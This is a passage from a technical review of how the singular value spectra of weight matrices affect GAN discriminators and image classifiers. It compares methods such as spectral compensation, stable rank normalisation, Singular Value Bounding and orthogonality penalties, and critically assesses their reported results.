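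The form of the weights is another possible cause. The spectral constraint, which uses the UEVᵀ form, also produced almost no decay but scored 8.97, so nearly half of the 0.44-point difference was present before Jiang and colleagues added the divergence regulariser. This could be because U and V both change at every step, which moves W along a different path, and possibly further, than if the optimiser adjusted its entries directly. The FID results fit the spectrum explanation better, because FID improved by only 0.5 between orthogonal regularisation and the spectral constraint, and by another 2.1 with the regulariser.

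No experiment tests a UEVᵀ discriminator with every entry of E fixed at 1, which would have the same spectrum as ideal orthogonal regularisation and the same form as the new methods. A score near 8.77 would mean the gain probably comes from the spectrum, and a score near 9.2 would suggest it comes from the parameterisation. The spectral constraint is close to this control, but it still lets singular values fall below 1.

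Scale is harder to rule out as an explanation, because slower decay also makes a layer pass on more of a typical signal when the largest singular value stays at 1. For a random input to a 512-by-512 layer, the average squared length of the output is 0.3 per cent of the input's if the singular values are 1/k, and 100 per cent if they are all 1. Under Lin and colleagues' gradient account, the D-optimal regulariser should therefore improve training even if the extra directions carried no useful features. Multiplying the weights whose singular values decay quickly by a constant, tuned as Lin and colleagues tuned theirs, would test this explanation.

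The divergence regulariser changes the scale in the opposite direction. Ignoring the nonlinearities, seven layers with its spectrum shorten a typical signal by about a third compared with exactly flat layers, yet it did better than the nearly flat spectral constraint. This counts against a simple rule that larger signals are better. But Lin and colleagues found two separate ranges of good scaling constants for SN-GAN on CIFAR-10, so the scores do not simply rise or fall with scale.

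The results also depended little on the strength of the regularisation. Jiang and colleagues report similar results for any D-optimal weight γ between 0.2 and 5. In the simplified balance e = γ/g, raising γ from 0.2 to 5 would multiply an intermediate singular value by 25, or by less if it reached the limit of 1 first. Either the real spectra moved much less than this, or the scores do not depend closely on the rate of decay. Results from the two best methods suggest the second explanation. The singular values of the D-optimal discriminators spread over a much wider range than those of the divergence-regularised ones, but the inception scores on STL-10 were similar, at 9.25 and 9.21.

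None of these experiments compared the discriminator's scores on training and held-out images, so they did not measure a generalisation gap. Inception score and FID cannot detect memorisation. Jiang and colleagues' bound for GANs depends only on the spectral norms, so it does not distinguish the regularised discriminators from those with fast decay either. The experiments therefore support the claim that slow decay can improve generated images, but they do not show whether it does so by improving generalisation.

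They also did not count how many kinds of image each generator produced, so their conjecture about mode collapse remained untested. The evidence they cite for it comes from Miyato and colleagues, who measured the similarity between pairs of generated ImageNet pictures from the same class. The similarity was 0.101 for SN-GAN and about 0.25 for the earlier AC-GAN, where a lower number means more variety. Because these are two different GANs, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of singular value decay.

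### CIFAR-10 and the question of replication

Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results on CIFAR-10 to the dataset being too easy. Their GANs came much closer to the inception score of real images on CIFAR-10 than on STL-10. They infer that slow decay helps when the data are complicated and the discriminator needs high capacity. The ImageNet result fits this, and so does the argument that a flatter spectrum lets a discriminator capture more features.

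An easy dataset could explain why slow decay did not help, but not why it did harm. The ResNet's score on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.15, more than twice the standard deviation of either method, and its FID also worsened. CIFAR-10 still left room for improvement, since the best FID in the study was 19.5 and the real images scored 7.8. Difficulty was also not the only difference between the two sets of experiments. STL-10 images were larger, the convolutional GANs trained on them for twice as long, and the ResNet discriminator for STL-10 had five blocks that widened from 64 to 1,024, whereas the one for CIFAR-10 had four blocks of width 128. Varying the difficulty of the data while keeping the network fixed would test the explanation more directly.

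No independent group appears to have published a rerun of these regularisers with the same networks. Later work on discriminator spectra used other methods, so it can support or weaken the general hypothesis but cannot confirm the score of 9.25 on STL-10. A replication would need to tune each method separately, because Jiang and colleagues trained all their convolutional GANs with a learning rate of 0.0002. Miyato and colleagues had found that rate best for orthogonal regularisation on STL-10, whereas SN-GAN did best at 0.0001. Jiang and colleagues' SN-GAN baseline still scored 8.83, above the 8.69 that Miyato and colleagues had obtained at their preferred rate. But part of the 0.42-point lead over that baseline could reflect how well the shared settings suited each method.

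## Preventing spectral collapse and lowering stable rank in GAN discriminators

Jiang and colleagues conjectured that slow singular value decay helps to prevent mode collapse, but did not test this. Liu and colleagues tested it by tracking the whole spectrum of SN-GAN discriminators during training. Whenever a GAN collapsed, most of its discriminator's singular values dropped towards zero, and keeping them large prevented the collapse. Sanyal and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since shrinking every singular value except the largest improved their GANs. The results are compatible if discriminators do best with a spectrum somewhere between steep and flat. Liu and colleagues also found evidence for this, as completely flat spectra made a wide discriminator overfit.

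### Mode collapse and spectral collapse

Liu and colleagues trained SN-GAN in 26 settings: 20 on CIFAR-10, four on STL-10 and two on ImageNet. They varied the batch size (the number of images per training step) and the number of channels in the discriminator, because earlier work had linked large batches and small discriminators to mode collapse. They used inception score, FID and the images themselves to judge whether a GAN had collapsed, and did not count how many kinds of image each GAN could produce.

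Ten of the 26 GANs collapsed, and in those ten the discriminator's spectrum changed abruptly partway through training. Spectral normalisation held the largest singular value at 1, but most of the others became very small. Liu and colleagues call this spectral collapse. It affected nearly every layer, apart from some that serve as shortcut connections. In the other 16 GANs, the spectra kept roughly the same shape throughout training.

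The match is perfect, but the settings are not 26 independent tests, because collapse depended heavily on the width of the discriminator.

| Channels in the discriminator | Settings | Settings with both kinds of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 128 or 256 | 12 | 0 |
| 64 | 9 | 5 |
| 32 | 5 | 5 |

A narrow discriminator might cause mode collapse and spectral collapse separately. The nine settings with 64 channels are more informative because only some of them collapsed, and the two kinds of collapse still always occurred together. On CIFAR-10, these GANs remained stable with batches of 8, 16 or 32 images and collapsed with batches of 64, 128 or 256.

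The timing does not show which collapse causes the other. With 64 channels and a batch size of 128, the scores were good up to step 19,000. Both the scores and the singular values began to fall at step 20,000 and had dropped sharply by step 21,000. The discriminator may have lost directions first and so stopped detecting the lack of variety in the generator's images. Miyato and colleagues had warned that losing directions is especially harmful in the early layers, where missing features of the input can leave the discriminator too simple. Or the generator may have failed first. If its images were nearly identical, the discriminator could recognise them with very few features, and the other singular values might shrink because they were no longer needed.

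### Keeping the singular values up

To find out whether spectral collapse is a cause, Liu and colleagues prevented it. Their method, spectral regularisation, raises some singular values of the weight matrix and then divides the matrix by its spectral norm as usual. It comes in two versions:

- Static compensation raises the first i singular values to the level of the largest. With i = 1 it is the same as spectral normalisation.
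- Dynamic compensation records the highest ratio σ_k/σ₁ that each singular value has reached during training. If the current ratio is lower, it raises σ_k until the ratio is back at its peak.

Suppose a layer's singular values have fallen from (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7) to (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125). Static compensation with i = 2 gives (1, 1, 0.25, 0.125), which raises the stable rank from 1.33 to 2.08. Dynamic compensation restores the original spectrum, with a stable rank of 2.94.

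Over a whole training run, static compensation causes the discriminator to rely on the first i directions, and the remaining singular values end up almost at zero. Liu and colleagues set i to half the number of singular values by default. The spectrum then becomes a step, with half of the values at 1 and the rest near 0, so it does not decay slowly across all ranks.

The experiments used static compensation on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and dynamic compensation on ImageNet. No GAN collapsed in any of the 26 settings. The table shows some of the results.

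| Dataset | Batch size | Channels | Did SN-GAN collapse? | Inception score, SN-GAN → compensated | FID, SN-GAN → compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 128 | no | 8.15 → 8.35 | 22.31 → 24.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 128 | no | 8.61 → 8.72 | 21.01 → 19.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 64 | yes | 6.85 → 7.58 | 35.88 → 27.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 32 | yes | 4.30 → 5.00 | 85.15 → 56.11 |
| STL-10 | 256 | 128 | no | 9.10 → 9.11 | 40.11 → 40.08 |
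| ImageNet | 512 | 64 | no | 34.13 → 40.76 | 59.88 → 54.84 |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 64 | yes | 21.78 → 31.58 | 71.37 → 61.08 |

The inception score rose in every setting, but FID worsened in one, the first row of the table, although Liu and colleagues write that their method outperformed SN-GAN in all cases. They also overstate the average improvements, giving 13.9 per cent for inception score and 21.8 per cent for FID. The averages over their 26 settings are about 8 and 12 per cent.

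The inception score rose by about 14 per cent on average where SN-GAN had collapsed and by about 4 per cent elsewhere. For the collapsed GANs, Liu and colleagues used the best scores from before the collapse, so part of the larger gain comes from being able to continue training. Preventing collapse did not make up for a discriminator that was too small. With 32 channels, the compensated GANs had inception scores of at most 5.00 on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 8 for uncompensated GANs with 128 channels.

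Jiang and colleagues expected slow decay to help most on complicated data, and these results support that only in part. The largest gain without a collapse was on ImageNet, at 19 per cent. With 128 channels, however, the inception score rose by only 0.16 and 0.01 in the two STL-10 settings, compared with an average of 0.15 on CIFAR-10. (The STL-10 images were shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10's, which may have made them easier.)

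The best evidence that the spectrum matters comes from a resumed training run. On ImageNet with a batch size of 2,048, SN-GAN collapsed around step 40,000. Liu and colleagues took the networks saved at that step, switched on dynamic compensation and continued training. The GAN did not collapse, and its inception score eventually rose to 45 per cent above SN-GAN's best. Since both continuations started from the same weights, differences in initialisation or early training cannot explain the result.

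Scale could also explain these results, as in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. If a 512-by-512 layer has one singular value of 1 and the rest near 0, a random input keeps on average about 0.2 per cent of its squared length. Raising half of the singular values to 1 increases this to about 50 per cent. Compensation may therefore work partly by preventing gradients from vanishing, and Liu and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

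### How many singular values to raise

Liu and colleagues also varied i in static compensation, which shows how the scores respond to flatter spectra. They report the results for groups of settings.

| Group | Raising i from a quarter to half | Raising i from half to all |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 128 channels | better | worse |
| CIFAR-10, 256 channels | better | worse |
| STL-10 and ImageNet, 32 to 128 channels | better | worse |
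| CIFAR-10, 64 channels | better | better |

To explain the decline, they compared the discriminator's outputs on training, test and generated images, using a discriminator with 128 channels and a batch size of 128. As i increased, the scores for training images rose and those for generated images fell. The discriminator became better at telling the two apart, but partly by memorising the training images. Its outputs for training and test images had similar distributions with i at a quarter or half, but clearly different ones when all the singular values were equal.

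This is direct evidence of overfitting, in the sense closest to the one used for classifiers. It agrees with the norm-based bounds at fixed spectral norms and counts against the simplest form of the slow-decay hypothesis, that networks with flatter spectra always generalise better. However, the evidence is limited to plotted distributions for one wide discriminator, without a numerical value for the gap or a count of repeated runs.

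In a discriminator with 64 channels, the distributions for training and test images agreed at every value of i. A narrower network has fewer parameters with which to memorise, so it can probably use all its directions without overfitting. The best number of strong directions per layer seems to grow with the width of the network, rather than staying at about 64 for CIFAR-10. A fixed number would fit the results for 64 channels (all the directions) and 128 channels (roughly half), but the 256-channel discriminators did better with half their singular values raised, about 128, than with a quarter, about 64.

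A comparison of static and dynamic compensation in five settings fits the same explanation. Static compensation did better in the two settings where the discriminator had 128 or 256 channels, and dynamic compensation did better in the three where it had 32 or 64. Liu and colleagues recommend static compensation for small images with few categories and dynamic compensation for larger, more varied images. But two of the three settings where dynamic compensation did better used CIFAR-10, so width explains the results better than the dataset does. Static compensation leaves half the directions almost unused, which may limit overfitting in a wide discriminator but leave a narrow one with too little capacity.

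### Lowering the stable rank

Sanyal and colleagues started from the norm-based bounds and wanted discriminators that could distinguish real from generated images without memorising the training set. Their method, stable rank normalisation, first divides a weight matrix by its estimated spectral norm. It then separates the matrix into its leading component, u₁v₁ᵀ, and a remainder R containing all the other singular values. If the stable rank is above a target r, the method shrinks the remainder:

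W_new = u₁v₁ᵀ + R · √(r − 1) / ‖R‖_F.

The leading component contributes 1 to the sum of squared singular values and the rescaled remainder contributes r − 1, so the stable rank becomes r. For an m-by-n matrix, the target is r = c·min(m, n), where c is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every layer. If the stable rank is already at or below the target, the method makes no further change.

The spectrum (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7) has a stable rank of 2.94, and setting c = 0.5 gives a target of 2. The method multiplies the last three values by about 0.72, giving (1, 0.65, 0.57, 0.50). It removes no direction and preserves the ratios among those three values. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, among all matrices with the target stable rank and the same leading component, this one is closest to the original in Frobenius norm. The method takes about as much computation as spectral normalisation, because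 it needs only the largest singular value, its singular vectors and a Frobenius norm.

They tested it with a 32-layer ResNet for both the generator and the discriminator. In the conditional GANs below, the generator produces an image of a requested class.

| GAN on CIFAR-10 | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, SN-GAN | 8.22 | 20.67 |
| Unconditional, c = 0.7 | 8.53 | 19.83 |
| Unconditional, c = 0.5 | 8.33 | 19.57 |
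| Conditional, SN-GAN | 8.71 | 16.04 |
| Conditional, c = 0.7 | 8.93 | 15.92 |
| Conditional, c = 0.5 | 8.76 | 16.89 |

A mild limit on the stable rank gave the best inception score in both the unconditional and the conditional GAN. The stricter limit of c = 0.5 improved FID slightly in the unconditional GAN but made it worse than SN-GAN's in the conditional one. On CIFAR-100, stable rank normalisation improved FID from 23.2 to 19.55 but lowered the inception score from 9.04 to 8.85.

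The unconditional gain is less certain than it looks from the small standard deviations, because Sanyal and colleagues copied the SN-GAN scores from Miyato and colleagues instead of rerunning that baseline, and SN-GAN's score varies considerably with the training setup. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, SN-GAN with 128 channels scored between 8.15 and 8.61 on CIFAR-10 depending on the batch size. Stable rank normalisation scored 8.53, which is within that range.

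With c = 0.1, the inception score dropped sharply. The discriminator gave real and generated images nearly the same scores, and Sanyal and colleagues conclude that it no longer had the capacity to tell them apart. The signals passing through it may also have become too weak. A square layer with spectral norm 1 multiplies the squared length of a random input, on average, by the stable rank divided by the width, which is at most c. Over ten layers, ignoring nonlinearities and shortcut connections, a typical signal would shrink to about a sixth of its length at c = 0.7 and to a hundred-thousandth at c = 0.1. As with compensation, the experiment changes the scale of the signals along with the singular value decay.

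Sanyal and colleagues also used the neural divergence score, a version of the measure that Gulrajani and colleagues used to detect memorisation. A new network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the score is its average loss on the generated images, so in this version a higher score means more convincing images. Stable rank normalisation raised the score from 10.69 to 11.97 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.36 to 0.64 on CelebA, a set of face photographs. On CIFAR-10 the new network was trained on held-out real images, so this result is the closest to a test of whether the generator generalises. On CelebA it was trained on the GAN's own training images, so a generator that memorised them would also score well.

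The CIFAR-10 values, however, are hard to interpret. The loss on a generated image is log(1 + exp(f)), where f is the network's output. A network that outputs 0 for every image has a loss of only 0.69 on both generated and real images. Values above 10 suggest that the network trained badly or that the score was not calculated as described. The CelebA values are plausible, and 0.64 is close to the score of a network that cannot tell real images from generated ones.

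### Whether the two experiments conflict

Stable rank normalisation with c = 0.7 still permits slow singular value decay. In a 512-by-512 layer, the target stable rank is about 358, which allows one singular value of 1 and 511 values of 0.84. Even with c = 0.5, the other 511 values can all be 0.71. Sanyal and colleagues therefore showed that discriminators can do well when their spectra are prevented from becoming almost flat, but not that fast decay is better.

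The two sets of results are easier to compare as shares of the largest possible stable rank. The shares below for static compensation are based on the assumption that the singular values beyond i are close to zero, as Liu and colleagues observed.

| Method | Share of maximum stable rank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank normalisation, c = 0.1 | at most 10% | inception score drops sharply |
| Static compensation, i = a quarter | about 25% | worse than i = half |
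| Static compensation, i = half | about 50% | best in three of four groups |
| Stable rank normalisation, c = 0.5 | at most 50% | mixed, but inception scores above SN-GAN's |
| Stable rank normalisation, c = 0.7 | at most 70% | best inception scores |
| Static compensation, i = all | 100% | overfitting in a wide discriminator, best in the 64-channel group |

Both studies are therefore consistent with an optimal stable rank of roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the maximum for wide discriminators on CIFAR-10, and a higher one for narrow discriminators. This estimate is rough. The spectra differ in shape even when their stable ranks match, since static compensation produces a step and stable rank normalisation produces a drop after the first singular value. Sanyal and colleagues also set upper limits on stable rank without reporting the values their GAN discriminators reached, so the best value could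 be well below 70 per cent.

The two methods may also act on different layers. In the SN-GAN discriminator of Miyato and colleagues, the last convolutional layer had a much steeper spectrum than the earlier ones. In a network like this, a limit of 50 per cent would probably affect only the flatter layers, while static compensation would have its largest effect on the steepest. Both methods could then improve the same discriminator by moving different layers towards an intermediate stable rank. An experiment could test this by setting the stable rank of each layer separately while keeping the scale of the signals fixed.

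These results are consistent with a weaker form of Jiang and colleagues' hypothesis. Their best discriminators also had spectra between flat and steep, but those trained with the divergence regulariser were closer to flat than the range suggested here. The best value may differ between their convolutional discriminators and these ResNets because the architectures are different.

### BigGAN's discriminators

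BigGAN, a much larger image generator that also uses spectral normalisation, shows that a discriminator can have slow decay at the top of its spectrum and still memorise its training data. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, tracked the three largest singular values of every weight matrix. In the discriminator, the ratio of the first to the second stayed around 1, which BigGAN's developers took as a sign of slow decay. However, the top three values reveal little about the rest of the spectrum, since the spectrum (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) would give the same ratio.

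Before training broke down, these discriminators correctly classified more than 98 per cent of ImageNet's training images as real, but only 50 to 55 per cent of its validation images. BigGAN's developers did not consider this a failure, because the discriminator only has to give the generator a useful signal and does not need to generalise. BigGAN set new records for inception score and FID on ImageNet, and its outputs were visibly different from the nearest training images. A GAN can therefore produce good images even when its discriminator overfits, which makes it less certain that overfitting caused the lower scores when Liu and colleagues raised all the singular values.

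BigGAN's training eventually broke down too, but in a different way from the collapses described above. Some of the generator's singular values exploded, while the discriminator's only jumped. The ratio of the discriminator's first singular value to its second remained well behaved, but it would have risen steeply if all the values except the first had fallen towards zero. Spectral collapse in the discriminator therefore probably does not accompany every breakdown of GAN training.

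Strong orthogonal regularisation of BigGAN's discriminator prevented the breakdown but made the images substantially worse. Other strong penalties did the same. This agrees with the sweep over i, in which the flattest spectra gave worse scores in most groups, although BigGAN's result concerns stability as well as flatness.

### Preconditioning layers

Compensation requires a singular value decomposition, whereas a preconditioning layer reshapes the spectrum using only matrix multiplications. Fang and colleagues proposed this layer for GANs in 2021, and *PC Layer* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models.

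The method relies on the fact that WWᵀW has the same singular vectors as W but cubes its singular values. Further multiplications by WWᵀ give the fifth power, the seventh and so on. Adding these matrices with suitable coefficients therefore applies a polynomial g to every singular value at once. Wang and colleagues first divide W by an estimate of its spectral norm and then choose g to approximate a simple rule: divide singular values below a cutoff b by b, and set those above it to 1. Their mildest polynomial, for b = 0.8, is

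g(σ) = 1.507σ − 0.507σ³.

It turns the spectrum (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) into about (1, 0.69, 0.37, 0.19), which raises the stable rank from 1.33 to 1.65. The paper's strongest polynomial, for b = 0.3, has degree 9 and gives about (1, 1.02, 0.77, 0.44), with a stable rank of 2.72. The polynomial is part of the network during training, so gradients pass through it. However, g(0) is always 0, so the layer cannot restore a direction whose singular value is zero, and it can do little for one whose singular value is close to zero.

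Wang and colleagues deliberately avoid making the spectrum flat. If every layer of a linear network is orthogonal, the product of the layers is too, so the network cannot stretch one direction more than another. This argument is weaker for nonlinear networks, which can be very flexible with orthogonal layers if they use GroupSort. But Wang and colleagues also report that nearly perfect flattening can hurt performance in practice, which is consistent with the GAN results.

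### How recent GANs regularise their discriminators

A prominent recent GAN controls the discriminator's gradients and places no constraint on the spectrum of its weights. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built R3GAN as a simpler replacement for the widely used StyleGAN2. Its discriminator has no normalisation layers. Instead, two penalties limit how steeply its output D(x) changes with the image x:

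R₁ = (γ/2) · E_real ‖∇D(x)‖² and R₂ = (γ/2) · E_generated ‖∇D(x)‖².

Here γ sets the strength of the penalties. They limit the discriminator's overall sensitivity near real and generated images, but do not require any layer to have a particular spectrum.

Huang and colleagues address mode collapse by changing the training objective. The objective for their model, R3GAN, compares each generated image with a real one. The usual objective scores real and generated images separately, so the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary. They tested R3GAN's objective on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, and used a classifier to count how many kinds the generator produced.

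| Objective | Penalties | Kinds of image produced |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | R₁ and R₂ | 693 |
| Paired | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 |
| Either | R₁ only | training failed |

A GAN can therefore avoid mode collapse without direct control of the spectrum. The experiment does not show how the discriminator's singular values changed, so slow decay may still have developed during training. R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on a dataset of faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, using networks of similar capacity.

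Other researchers have adopted the same approach. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) follows R3GAN's recommendations for a GAN baseline and gradually weakens both penalties during training. These examples are too few to show that researchers have abandoned spectrum control in GANs, but the 2026 work on preconditioning layers has moved from GANs to language models.

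Gradient penalties and a lower stable rank may still have a similar effect. With both penalties, the discriminator's gradients had about the same average squared size on real and generated images, even early in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may reduce overfitting, because Fang and colleagues saw the two sizes diverge when a discriminator began to overfit. Sanyal and colleagues found the same balance in discriminators trained with stable rank normalisation, but not in SN-GAN's.

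## Experiments on image classifiers

Test accuracy is easier to interpret than inception score or FID, so image classifiers allow a more direct test of whether slow singular value decay improves generalisation. The results conflict on whether slower or faster decay helps. Jia and colleagues kept singular values near 1, which makes decay slow, and lowered test error in every network they tried. Sanyal and colleagues raised test accuracy by lowering the stable rank, which makes decay faster, in one case with an architecture and dataset that Jia and colleagues also used. Most of the studies report only test accuracy, so their gains could come from fitting the training data better. The few measurements of the generalisation gap favour a lower stable rank.

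### Singular Value Bounding and orthogonality penalties

Keeping weight matrices exactly orthogonal takes a lot of computation, because every training step needs a matrix decomposition to restore orthogonality. Singular Value Bounding, the method of Jia and colleagues, makes the correction less often. The network starts with orthogonal weights and trains normally for one epoch, which is one pass over the training data. The method then computes the singular values of each weight matrix, raises any below 1/(1 + ε) to that bound, and lowers any above 1 + ε to that bound. With ε = 0.05, the bounds are about 0.95 and 1.05, so the singular values (1.2, 1, 0.8, 0.5) become (1.05, 1, 0.95, 0.95).

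Jia and colleagues see an advantage in this freedom between corrections. Their isometry bound limits only the generalisation gap, but test error also depends on training error. A network confined to exactly orthogonal matrices may miss a nearby solution that fits the training data better.

Another way to keep singular values near 1 is orthogonal regularisation, which the GAN experiments also used. Its usual form is the soft penalty

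λ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where λ sets its strength. If W has at least as many rows as columns, this adds up the squared differences between each squared singular value and 1. Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, introduced stronger versions. One of them, SRIP, penalises only the largest difference. For the spectrum (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7), the differences are 0, 0.19, 0.36 and 0.51, so the soft penalty pushes the last three values upwards, while SRIP pushes only the last.

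Bansal and colleagues tested their orthogonality penalties on three kinds of residual network and found that stronger forms brought larger gains in accuracy. They note that orthogonality can also stabilise the signals passing between layers and make optimisation more efficient. Higher accuracy in their tests therefore does not necessarily mean a smaller generalisation gap.

Jia and colleagues compared all these methods on CIFAR-10 using two 20-layer networks, a plain convolutional network and a ResNet with shortcut connections.

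| Method | Test error, plain network | Test error, ResNet | Seconds per step, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.68% | 10.27% | 0.070 |
| Exact orthogonality | 10.85% | 9.03% | 0.203 |
| Soft penalty | 10.39% | 8.91% | 0.093 |
| SRIP | 10.67% | 8.72% | 0.076 |
| Singular Value Bounding | 11.41% | 8.76% | 0.072 |

Exact orthogonality took almost three times as long per step as Singular Value Bounding, but it was not the best method in either network. The improvement varied more between networks than between methods. Controlling the spectrum lowered the error by 5 to 6 percentage points in the plain network, but by only 1.2 to 1.6 points in the ResNet. The ResNet's shortcut connections already help gradients reach the early layers, so the plain network had more to gain from easier optimisation. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from faster or better fitting.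 Measuring how much would require training errors, but Jia and colleagues report only test errors.

### Batch normalisation can undo a flat spectrum

The baseline in this comparison was also unusual, because orthogonal weights conflict with batch normalisation. Most modern image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output by a separate factor. A layer with weight matrix W therefore in effect multiplies its input by GW, where G is the diagonal matrix of these factors.

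Jia and colleagues prove that if W has perpendicular rows of length 1, the singular values of GW are the absolute values of the factors. Suppose a layer has four units, a W of this kind and factors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. W has a stable rank of 4 because its singular values all equal 1, but GW has a stable rank of 1.33, so measuring W alone would give the wrong answer about what the layer does to its input.

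For the 20-layer networks, Jia and colleagues therefore used a version of batch normalisation with a single factor per layer. The baseline used it too, so its 16.68 per cent is not a result for ordinary training with standard batch normalisation. In later experiments they used a milder version, bounded batch normalisation, which keeps each factor within a band around the layer's average.

A test on a 68-layer ResNet gives a better idea of the gain under normal conditions. Jia and colleagues ran seven combinations of regularisation and batch normalisation, including ordinary training, five times each. The mean test errors all lay between 5.88 and 6.43 per cent, so no method improved on ordinary training by more than 0.55 percentage points. Singular Value Bounding and SRIP both did better than the soft penalty, and bounded batch normalisation slightly improved Singular Value Bounding's results.

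### Larger networks and smaller training sets

The next table gives test errors for larger networks, with and without the combination of Singular Value Bounding and bounded batch normalisation. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. The ImageNet errors are on the validation images.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | With both methods |
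|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 56 layers | 5.68% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.78% | 3.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 4.12% | 3.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 56 layers | 27.71% | 26.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 20.02% | 18.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt | 20.65% | 16.94% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 21.00% | 20.74% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 22.32% | 21.80% |
| ImageNet | ResNeXt | 19.39% | 18.89% |

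The error fell in all nine cases, though by only about half a point or less on ImageNet. However, Jia and colleagues set ε to 0.5 here, which allows singular values from 0.67 to 1.5, so the spectra did not need to be nearly flat. A layer with singular values spread evenly over that band has a stable rank of about 55 per cent of the maximum, and the band permits a stable rank as low as about 20 per cent.

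The isometry bound does not justify such a wide band. In a plain 56-layer network, the product of the largest permitted singular values is about 7 billion, so the bound is far too large to be informative. The experiments therefore support keeping singular values away from extremes, but they do not show that equal singular values are best.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the gains were generally larger on CIFAR-100 because it has fewer examples per class. To test this, they trained the ResNeXt on a tenth, a fifth, a half and all of ImageNet's training images. Ordinary training gave errors of 44.10, 34.21, 25.32 and 19.39 per cent respectively. Spectrum control reduced the error at every size, and by more on smaller training sets.

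The larger improvement with fewer training images is what one would expect if the method reduces overfitting, which is worse when data are scarce. But Jia and colleagues used the same training procedure throughout, so the number of epochs probably stayed the same. The network trained on a tenth of the images would then have made only a tenth as many updates and would benefit more from faster optimisation. It also had more room to improve. Comparing the networks at equal training error would separate these explanations.

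The same ResNeXt also had lower errors on ImageNet images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, at all five levels of severity. These images are outside the training distribution, so the generalisation gap does not measure performance on them.

### Controlling the degree of orthogonality

Singular Value Bounding sets limits on how unequal the singular values may be. *Controllable Orthogonalization in Training DNNs* (2020) describes a way to adjust their inequality in steps, without computing them. The network trains a matrix Z and derives the weights W from it. The method first divides Z by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeats a short series of matrix multiplications whose effect on each singular value σ is

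σ ← 1.5σ − 0.5σ³.

This rule moves every singular value between 0 and 1 closer to 1, and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The number of repetitions therefore determines how close the weights are to orthogonal. The table shows the effect of applying the rule to a matrix Z with singular values (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125).

| Repetitions | Singular values of W | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87, 0.43, 0.22, 0.11 | 1.33 |
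| 1 | 0.97, 0.61, 0.32, 0.16 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.00, 0.94, 0.65, 0.35 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.96, 0.70 | 3.41 |

Gradients pass through these multiplications during training, as they do in a preconditioning layer, whereas Singular Value Bounding changes the weights after the optimiser finishes an epoch.

In principle, varying the number of repetitions could show which rate of decay gives the best test accuracy, but it also changes the scale of the weights. For a 512-by-512 matrix whose singular values are all equal, dividing by the Frobenius norm reduces each value to 0.044, and five repetitions raise it only to about 0.33. The repetitions keep the singular values equal but make the layer's output more than seven times larger. A fair test of decay would require rescaling the weights for each number of repetitions, or using batch normalisation to remove the difference in scale.

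### Lower stable rank on CIFAR-100

Sanyal and colleagues encouraged faster singular value decay in classifiers with stable rank normalisation, which they also applied to GAN discriminators. The method combines spectral normalisation with a limit on each layer's stable rank, set as a fraction c of the maximum. They tested c = 0.3 and c = 0.5 on CIFAR-100 with five architectures: ResNet-110, WideResNet-28-10, DenseNet-100, VGG-19 and AlexNet. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

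ResNet-110 reached a test accuracy of about 73 per cent with stable rank normalisation, compared with 72.4 per cent for ordinary training and 71.5 per cent for spectral normalisation alone. Stable rank normalisation also beat both alternatives in the other architectures, except that with c = 0.5 it only matched spectral normalisation on AlexNet. Sanyal and colleagues give 75 per cent confidence intervals from five runs. The more common 95 per cent intervals would be about twice as wide, so the smaller leads are uncertain.

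Both limits require the singular values to decay faster than they do in random weights. Before training, a 3-by-3 convolution kernel with equal numbers of input and output channels, reshaped in the usual way, has a stable rank of about 56 per cent of the maximum. Still, c = 0.3 does not force a layer to rely on a few directions. For example, a 512-by-512 layer can meet this limit with one singular value of 1 and the other 511 at about 0.55.

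Stable rank normalisation cannot let a network represent any function that spectral normalisation rules out, because every matrix it produces has spectral norm 1 and is therefore permitted by spectral normalisation too. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that spectral normalisation reduces a network's capacity to learn and that stable rank normalisation restores it, which cannot be right if capacity means the range of functions that a network can represent. Stable rank normalisation must have helped either by steering training towards better solutions or by narrowing the generalisation gap.

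In a further experiment, Sanyal and colleagues stopped training each network when it first reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training data, or 55 per cent for AlexNet, which never exceeded that with c = 0.3. Stable rank normalisation again gave higher test accuracy than the alternatives. Because the training accuracies were equal, the networks with lower stable rank had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, and a better fit to the training data cannot explain their advantage. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

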